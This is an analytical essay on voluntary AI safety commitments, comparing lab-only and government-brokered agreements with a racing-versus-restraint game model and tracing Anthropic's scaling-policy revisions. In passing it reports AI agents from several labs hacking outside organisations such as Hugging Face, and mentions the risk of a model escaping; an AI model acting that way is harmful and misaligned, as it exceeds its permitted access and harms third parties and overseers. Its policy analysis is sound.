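# Government-brokered and lab-only AI safety agreements: how much force each has, and how to count them as coordination

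## What these agreements are, and why a second signature matters

AI safety agreements are public promises about how companies will build and release their most capable AI models. The companies that train these models are called frontier labs, and they typically promise to test a model before release and let outsiders check the results. Nearly all of these promises are voluntary commitments, which means no law required the conduct when the company promised it. Labs have made them alone, jointly with rivals, and at the request of governments. The United States often has little else to rely on. Sanger (2026) points out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals for a new data centre than for the models it will help to create.

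Two events in September 2026 raise the question of what a government adds. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that called on labs to slow the improvement of their models, which he calls pacing, so that safety work could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay on social media within nine hours. They did not sign an agreement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Donald Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). None of the accord's four layers of controls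 and audits limits the speed of development.

It is unclear which of the two is worth more, since the first had more demanding content but only the second had signatures. It is also not obvious that either was coordination, which here means two or more labs each acting differently because the others have agreed to do so too. A chief executive can praise a rival's essay and change nothing. A company can sign a text that describes what it already does, and NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) noted that the companies were already taking, or had previously promised, some of the accord's steps.

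### Four arrangements and three kinds of force

The arrangements differ in who brings them about and who takes on duties under them. The simplest is the single-lab commitment. In the September essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, whatever other labs did. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman then said OpenAI would do the same. These were two single-lab commitments rather than a joint one, because there was no common text and Anthropic's promise did not depend on OpenAI's. A conditional commitment, which is a promise to act only if named others do too, is much rarer.

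A joint commitment by several labs is still lab-only if no government arranges or signs it. An example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023 to cooperate on safety research and share what they learn.

A government-brokered agreement is a common text that companies sign because a government convened them, drafted the text or announced it. The standard example is the set of commitments that President Joe Biden obtained from leading AI companies in July 2023. In a government-joined agreement, the government is a party with its own duties. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each made an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit of the Commerce Department. The labs agreed to give the institute access to new models, and the institute agreed to test them and report on possible safety improvements.

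The September accord belongs with the government-brokered agreements. Trump signed it, but a president's signature does not determine an agreement's category, and every duty in the wording that Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quoted falls on the companies.

Force here means a promise's power to change conduct. A promise has legal force if a court or regulator can act on a breach. Voluntary commitments usually start with little legal force but may gain more through codification, which means being written into a law or regulation. Political force is pressure from officials, the press and the public, and it can be considerable even when a promise has no legal force. Practical force depends on what companies can be seen to do after making the promise.

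An agreement can have one of the three without the others. A president backed the 2023 commitments, yet *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their conduct and found an average of 52%. The scores rest on what the companies had publicly disclosed, so a lab that did the work without disclosing it would score the same as one that did nothing. A high score shows that a company behaved as promised, but not how much of that it would have done anyway.

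### A game with two labs

More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They wrote that no lab could ease off alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the labs' position to the game theory problem in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

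Suppose there are only two labs, A and B. Each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or to restrain itself and take the time safety work needs. If both restrain themselves, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2, because neither gains on the other and both carry more risk. If only one races, it takes the lead and gets 4, and the other gets 0. These numbers are illustrative.

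| Payoff to lab A | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 4 (2.5 with the penalty below) | 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had restrained. A promise alone does not help, because even if A were certain that B would keep its word, A would still get 4 by racing and only 3 by restraining.

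A penalty of 1.5 for breaking the agreement while the partner restrains would change A's choice. The penalty could be a fine, lost customers, resignations or an angry president; the arithmetic is the same. Racing alone is now worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so A's best choice depends on B's. If A estimates the probability that B will restrain as p, restraint is worth 3p + 0(1 − p), or 3p, and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Restraint is better when 3p > 2 + 0.5p, which means p is above 0.8. At p = 0.7, A expects 2.1 from restraint and 2.35 from racing, so it races. At p = 0.9, it expects 2.7 from restraint and 2.45 from racing, so it restrains.

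Each lab's signature is useful to the other if it raises p above the threshold. Even a sincere signature leaves both labs racing if it only raises p from 0.5 to 0.7.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a general rule for two AI companies. A company should cooperate when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d, where p is the probability that the other company cooperates, a is the payoff from mutual cooperation, b from cooperating alone, c from defecting alone and d from mutual defection. Cooperation therefore becomes easier with more trust (a higher p), a larger shared gain (a), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (b), a smaller gain from defecting alone (c) or a worse outcome when both defect (d). The penalty of 1.5 lowers only c.

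Fear can lower d, the payoff from a mutual race. If lab chiefs came to see a mutual race as worth 1 instead of 2, with the penalty still in place, the threshold would drop from 0.8 to about 0.67. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in a model of two states developing superintelligence. When the states expect little harm from losing control of the technology, racing can be the only stable outcome. As the harm they expect rises, there are conditions in which both prefer a mutual pause and the remaining obstacle is fear of pausing alone. The model applies to companies only by analogy, but it suggests one way to read the events of September 2026. Amodei said he wrote the essay partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's. If the other chiefs drew the same lesson, their payoffs may have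 changed before anyone signed anything.

The game leaves out a good deal, including that real labs meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. In the first version, which has no outside penalty, suppose a lab cheats and its rival responds by racing in every later round. The cheater gains 1 in the round when it cheats and loses 1 in each later round, so it ends up worse off if it values each round at more than half of the one before. So rivals can in principle punish cheating without a government, provided there are enough later rounds. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a single round, and Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer.

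The number of labs matters too. Suppose A benefits from restraint only if four rivals all restrain, and they decide independently. For the chance that all four restrain to reach 0.8, A must put the chance for each at about 0.95. Askell and colleagues also conceded that companies may be unable to see whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and they can punish a rival only for a clear breach.

### What a broker could supply

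A government that brings labs together might supply a penalty, reliable information about the other side, or only an occasion to sign. These have quite different effects on the game.

A penalty changes the payoffs, but it has to be big enough. In the example, it must exceed 1, or racing alone would still yield at least as much as mutual restraint. A law can go further than the penalty of 1.5 above by punishing racing whatever the rival does. If every lab that races loses 1.5, the payoff from a mutual race and the threshold both fall to 0.5. If every lab that races loses more than 2, restraint is the best choice whatever the other lab does, so trust no longer matters. A law also reaches labs that would never sign. Amodei made this argument for regulation in a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes and attacks.

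Information changes p. Evaluators who work inside a lab mainly provide information, and Amodei called them the key step for making pacing promises verifiable. They need not come from a government, and the essay's example is METR, a non-profit. But in the first version of the game, information without a penalty achieves nothing, because A races even at p = 1. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised this objection to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. Askell and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why observers generally rate self-regulation in the US nuclear power industry above the chemical industry's programme. The nuclear body has an agreement with a regulator that can monitor it and impose sanctions.

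An occasion to sign matters least of the three, though it may still have some value. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, wrote after the September lunch that only Trump could have convened all these leaders, which may well be true. Meeting does not change what any of them gains by racing. It could change what they expect of each other, since, as Askell and colleagues observed, cooperation sometimes cannot begin until the parties all know that they share a concern. A meeting might be enough for labs already close to cooperating, but it would not be enough for labs that deeply distrust each other or face no penalty.

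### Two opposing starting views

One view is that official backing adds pressure and opens a path to law. A company will find it harder to quietly drop a promise made to a president in front of cameras than one made on its own website, because at least one powerful person has a reason to notice. A common text also gives legislators something to work from. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations, and Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that it was "a start". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation and presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following them. Sacks defended the accord on other grounds. Sanger quoted Sacks as writing that the companies were accepting responsibility and new audits now, and that this was far better than waiting years for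 an international agreement that would probably never come.

The opposing view is that government brokering produces weak agreements that then delay legislation. Six competing companies and a president will all sign only what the least willing of them accepts. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an unsigned commentary, complained that the accord's terms fell short of what any signatory had publicly demanded that month and included no deadlines, named auditors or consequences. It documents such demands only from Anthropic and OpenAI, so "any" is too strong, but the contrast holds for those two.

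The argument about delay rests on timing. In mid-September, members of Congress were pleading with the Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI, and Berkowitz suggested that a public turn to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not set. Politicians who would rather not legislate can use a signed accord as a reason not to. People who make this argument also doubt that the labs needed a broker, and they can cite Altman, who said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

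Some critics of the accord fear capture, which is easy to confuse with the fear of delay. AI Central expected that codification might well come, but that the signatories would by then have written the rules to suit themselves. Someone with this fear should expect a law that large labs find comfortable, rather than no law at all, as someone who fears delay should.

The 2023 commitments give both camps some evidence. Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write the pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration had recognised that voluntary pledges would not be enough, and that this was why an executive order followed. Trump overrode the order after returning to office. No one can know whether, without the pledges, the order would have come anyway or Congress would have passed something harder to undo.

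## Promises made by one lab, and what happened when they were changed

A lab can change a promise it made alone without anyone else's consent, so single-lab promises are the baseline for judging what a rival's signature or a government's involvement adds. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework (a lab's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when it finds them). Anthropic released it on 19 September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026.

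### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, by how dangerous their capabilities were. It explained the levels to the UK government in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, where it classified its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but it promised to write the safeguards for that level before reaching ASL-3.

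Each level required its own safeguards, some of which applied to training as well as release. A model can do harm before release, because someone might steal it and use it to make weapons of mass destruction, or it might escape while employees are using it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2023 required the company to test for dangerous capabilities every three months, and also whenever effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a warning would come well before a model crossed the threshold. If the safeguards were still not ready, Anthropic wrote, following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, delay their deployment, or both. When it announced the policy, Anthropic explained that the pause would be temporary.

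Anthropic can change its policy without the agreement of any regulator, rival or customer. Under the 2026 versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences.

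The trust has more power than "consulting" suggests. It can appoint four of the seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). But the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders backs them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this to win a dispute over delaying a model.

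Anthropic also judged its own compliance. Its page of policy updates lists the lapses it found in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and failed to design the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It considered the added risk minimal each time. The lapses were small and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily, but it then loosened rules it had broken, extending the three-month interval to six months and replacing the buffer with informal estimates.

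### From a promise to pause to a promise to consider it

| Effective date | Version | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | Promise to pause scaling or delay deployment if safeguards lag |
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | Looser testing rules; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | More detailed thresholds for weapons and AI research |
| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
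| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Full rewrite; unconditional promise dropped; promises tied to competitors added |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | Clearer AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | Trust may request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
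| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | Revised AI research threshold; fewer employees see fully unredacted risk reports |

The central promise remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* through the first three revisions. In both the 2024 and May 2025 versions, the company called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, split that commitment into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.0 also replaced some of the old requirements with a published roadmap of safety goals, which the company says are not "hard commitments". Anthropic also began to publish risk reports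 every three to six months.

The sentence closest to the old promise is now in an appendix to version 3.4, where Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy does not require it. Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it, and still be keeping to this statement.

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the two-lab game, this is the outcome where one lab restrains itself alone and gets nothing. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened, so it withdrew the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

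Anthropic's revised safety policy lists a few cases in which the company will delay and leaves the rest to its own judgement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one, but the policy contains no such rule and is looser than that.

The old rule was also becoming harder to apply as models got closer to its thresholds, because it was hard to measure whether a model had crossed one. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting more difficult. In Version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

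Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have understood the policy as a promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had spoken of revising the policy as they learned more, and that this was very different from following it only if everyone else did. The commenter argued that if the promise had been conditional all along, Anthropic could have said so in the policy.

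Karnofsky is right about the power to revise, but the wording supports the commenter's view. The opening summaries of the 2024 and 2025 versions, the part most people would have read, describe the commitment without any condition about rivals.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a third position, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking the commitments officially showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. But he also said that many people had relied on the commitments when making important decisions. In a second post, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

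### OpenAI's exception and Google's deletion

OpenAI's safety policy included an exception for responding to careless rivals ten months before Anthropic's did. OpenAI's basic rule, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes, is that it does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Under the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer.

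OpenAI restrains itself by default but can drop part of that restraint if a rival is careless. Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied by default on its own judgement, with a commitment to restraint that can apply when its rivals are careful. OpenAI's version keeps more of the original promise, but the minimum restraint it requires depends on how careless the least careful lab is.

Google's AI Principles of 2018, which followed employee protests over a Pentagon drone project, listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google removed the list and promised instead to use appropriate human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership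 in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

The old list had at least one visible effect. In October 2018 Google declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications. It would be much harder to hold Google to the new wording, because outsiders can often tell whether a company is building weapons but will struggle to show that its oversight was not "appropriate".

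### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Version 3.0 also contained Anthropic's first conditional commitments, and version 3.4 keeps them. They cover three situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
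- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can.
- A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The threshold for "highly capable" concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research. That would mean two years' progress in one, so if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

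On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

The conditional commitments should therefore matter now, yet neither of the two that require delay seems to apply. The first needs a clear lead, but Amodei said in November that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. The second needs strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have catastrophic risk under control. That evidence seems to be lacking, since the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces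 delay in training company's latest AI model* shows that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed between July and September 2026 that their models had hacked outside organisations.

This points to a weakness in the design. The duty to delay applies when Anthropic is far ahead or its competitors are careful, but it lapses when the labs are close together and some are careless. That is probably when a delay would do the most good and hurt Anthropic the most.

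In June 2026 Anthropic made a broader statement about pausing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes it as writing that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided the other leading labs could be seen to do the same. Anthropic also said that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

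None of those mechanisms existed when Anthropic wrote this. Until they do, the condition cannot be met, and Anthropic can keep its word by carrying on as before. "We expect that we would" is also closer to a forecast than a promise. If every lab said the same thing, each could wait for another to go first.

The statement could still influence a rival that was considering restraint, because it reduces what the rival can expect to lose by going first. In the two-lab game without a penalty, a lab gains from restraining itself first only if there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will notice and follow. If there is an 80% chance that Anthropic could verify a rival's pause and an 80% chance that it would then keep its word, the combined chance is 64%, just below that threshold. Better verification or a stronger promise would raise it. Felstead adds that antitrust law may forbid competitors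 from agreeing to pause at all.

### What the labs did without a promise

Anthropic paused some of its work in 2026, after dropping its promise to do so. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. It was the second leading lab to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI, which halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September when its researchers raised safety concerns.

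On 30 November Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's initial training from November to January. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety progress was not satisfactory by then. The company had also postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak, and it was moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research future ones.

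None of these steps depended on a rival doing the same. They are evidence that a lab may slow down without a binding promise, and that competition does not make unilateral restraint impossible, at least for a few weeks. But Anthropic decided when to begin and can stop whenever it chooses. Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The 2023 policy was supposed to make that decision depend less on what the company's leaders believed at the time.

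### What remained of the old promises

The best-documented commitments that remain are procedural. Anthropic still has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for employees to report breaches, and a plan for roughly annual outside reviews of whether it follows its own procedures. It has also promised to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections built under the old policy, including filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Some checks became stronger after the withdrawal, notably the trust's power to demand an outside review.

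The softer goals have produced some work too. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that would be as effective as all its paid outside testers combined. It reported success in October, almost three months early, in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and it might well have done the work without the goal.

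It is harder to establish whether other companies imitated Anthropic. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, and METR found conditions for halting development in eight of them. Meta, for example, promises to stop development if a model reaches a critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. Rivals' promises to halt thus did not depend on Anthropic keeping its own, although the survey predates the withdrawal and cannot show whether they have weakened since. It is also unclear how much Anthropic contributed to the spread of these frameworks. METR had introduced the idea earlier in 2023, and sixteen companies promised governments in May 2024 that they would publish such frameworks.

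Amodei's evidence for imitation comes from recruiting. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that candidates eager to fit in at Anthropic might cite practices they do not much care about. He also pointed out that a lab racing to stay ahead encourages its rivals to race too. Anthropic itself judged in February 2026 that some parts of its plan to influence others had worked and some had not.

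The old text also gave critics a standard for judging the new one, because Anthropic keeps past versions on its website and anyone can compare "commit to pause" with "strongly consider pausing". California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law does not give the Responsible Scaling Policy itself legal force, because Anthropic handles legal requirements that differ from the policy in separate documents.

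Withdrawing the promise seems to have cost Anthropic little, at least in money. Nine months later it raised a record $81.3 billion in its stock market debut. Its prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Even so, its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the November delay, though a one-day rise can have many causes.

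The larger harm may be that rivals and employees will trust Anthropic's next promise less, having seen it withdraw one that it had called a public commitment. Mowshowitz reasonably expected this to make trust and coordination harder, but no one has measured the effect, and other lab chiefs were quick to endorse Amodei's pacing essay in September. They gave up nothing by endorsing it, so their support is weak evidence of whether they would have slowed down because they trusted Anthropic's word.

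## Agreements among rival labs without a government

When rival labs make a promise together, each has a reason to object if another breaks it, a protection that a single-lab promise lacks. But this advantage is small if nobody can see a breach. In the joint arrangement with the best records, a senator and a non-profit did the checking rather than the rivals.

### The Munich election accord

In February 2024 a group of technology companies announced an accord on AI-generated election fakes at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of politicians and security officials. Twenty-seven companies signed, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and TikTok, but no governments did. Many of the signatories were not frontier labs. Arm, for example, designs computer processors.

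The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) contains eight commitments, which ran only "through 2024". The companies promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, assess their own models for election risks, and look for deceptive material on their platforms and deal with it. They also promised to share good practice with one another, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts and help to educate voters. The accord covered convincing audio, video and images that faked a candidate or election official, or that misled people about how to vote. It did not cover written text, or models intended for research or mainly for business customers.

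The wording was loose. Signatories would be "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels "as appropriate" and "seeking to" detect fakes. Two of the promises begin with "continuing", so a company could keep them by doing what it already did. PBS reported at the time that the vagueness and lack of binding requirements probably helped attract such a varied group of companies.

The accord gave no outsider the right to audit the signatories, and it contained no agreed measures of progress. Information about compliance comes mainly from *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), a review by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. The signatories had three chances to report what they had done. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, and 85% gave him some information. They could publish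 progress updates on the accord's website that September, and fewer than half did. The Brennan Center wrote to all 27 in December, and 12 replied. On average, the companies addressed 66.4% of the eight commitments across the three occasions.

Senator Warner got nearly twice the response that the Brennan Center, a non-profit, did. Companies may answer officials more readily. If so, a government can add some political force to an agreement it never signed. But Warner also asked first, and some companies may have felt by December that they had already answered. Google told the Brennan Center that the centre already had the company's latest update.

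The ratings in the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) measure how fully companies described their work much more than the work itself. The Brennan Center accepted every claim as true. It gave Google only partial credit for public education based on the company's website update, which mentioned support for "media literacy efforts" without details. Google had described the same commitment to Warner at greater length, citing election information panels and a €25 million investment in media literacy, and it got full credit for that account. According to the method appendix, 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had submitted no report. Anthropic got a "not met" rating because its letter to Warner covered seven commitments but left out voter education.

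Silence was arguably itself a breach, because the signatories had promised to be open with the public. Six months after Munich, CyberScoop's *Tech giants reveal plans to combat AI-fueled election antics* reported that policymakers and experts thought the companies were keeping some promises, failing to keep others and disclosing too little about both. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of any major election in 2024, but this does not show whether the accord had an effect, because there is no way to know how many fakes there would have been without it.

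### Comparing the accord with the White House promises

In its December letter to election accord signatories that had also signed the 2023 White House commitments, the Brennan Center asked about both agreements. This could have allowed a direct comparison of a lab-only agreement with a government-brokered one, by the same reviewer using the same method, but the centre published ratings only for the election accord.

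The nearest substitute is the study by Wang and colleagues, which gave companies an average score of 52% on the White House promises. The Brennan Center's 66.4% doesn't show that companies kept the lab-only promises better, because it is the share of commitments that companies mentioned in their reports, however thinly. The 52% is a score for conduct, which is a harder test. The groups of companies also differ, and many of the election signatories had no frontier models. Both methods penalise companies that say nothing, so both results indicate that disclosure was patchy under each kind of agreement.

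The Brennan Center (2025) released the companies' replies, with names removed from some of the emails. Google went through its White House promises one by one. It cited the Munich accord under its promise to help users recognise AI-generated content, and a research fund it had set up with other labs under its promise to test models for dangers. Amazon, asked about both agreements, sent one general statement that listed its memberships of industry bodies. So companies were offering one voluntary agreement as proof that they had kept another. Anyone who counts both agreements and the actions companies report under them may count some agreements twice.

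### The Frontier Model Forum

Google's research fund came from the Frontier Model Forum. No government arranged the forum, but its four founders set it up shortly after giving President Biden their commitments. One commitment was to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and an industry body was an obvious place to do this. Amazon had joined by January 2025.

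The fund, called the AI Safety Fund, started with $10 million from the founders and philanthropic partners. It pays independent researchers to develop better tests of frontier models, including methods of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Ten million dollars is not much for companies of this size, and Google's media literacy investment alone was more than twice as large. Still, outsiders can check whether the labs keep this promise by seeing whether researchers receive grants. It is much harder to find out whether one lab has warned another about a dangerous flaw.

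Neither the fund nor the exchange of information requires a member to slow its training or releases. This makes the forum easy to join, but it also makes membership weak evidence that a lab would give up an advantage for safety.

In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also cooperated to prevent others from copying their models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to gain some of its abilities cheaply. Preventing this protects each lab's revenue, so the labs had a private reason to help each other. They mostly lack such a reason when the benefit of restraint goes to the public.

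There is good theoretical reason to expect this kind of cooperation to be easier. Suppose that a lab loses 1 by reporting a suspicious customer, through staff time and what the report reveals about its own defences, and that its rival gains 3. If both labs share, each ends up with 2. A lab that takes its rival's report and sends nothing back gets 3, so each is still tempted to cheat. But the rival can then stop sharing, and the cheat will have gained 1 once and lost 2 in every later exchange. Cheating is worthwhile only if the lab values each exchange at less than a third of the one before. In the racing game without a penalty, the threshold was a half, so cooperation was more fragile. These numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, labs that share reports can cut off a cheat and go on sharing among themselves, whereas a lab that wants to punish a rival for racing has to start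 racing too, which exposes everyone to the extra risk.

A lab's willingness to report an incident probably also depends on what the report reveals about the lab. A lab whose model someone has copied is a victim, but a lab whose model has attacked another company looks careless and may prefer to talk to its lawyers before reporting. Sharing rules also can't produce a warning from a lab that hasn't noticed its own involvement. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

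The copying case fits the idea that labs cooperate more readily when the benefit is private, but it is only one case.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

Labs have much less of a private reason to cooperate on a slowdown, and the joint text on the subject came from their employees. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition dated 28 July, asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It does not ask any company to slow down immediately, or specify what the tools should be or who should decide to use them. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause.

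People with quite different views could sign the request because it was so modest. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed anyway because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

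The signatures were personal, but OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the petition too, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language, according to Axios. Mowshowitz also quoted a count from the day of publication, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, which found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing. None of the signatories had promised to do anything, so there were no commitments to check.

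### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's essay, about six weeks later, went further because it asked the labs to slow down now. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, as Anthropic promised to do.
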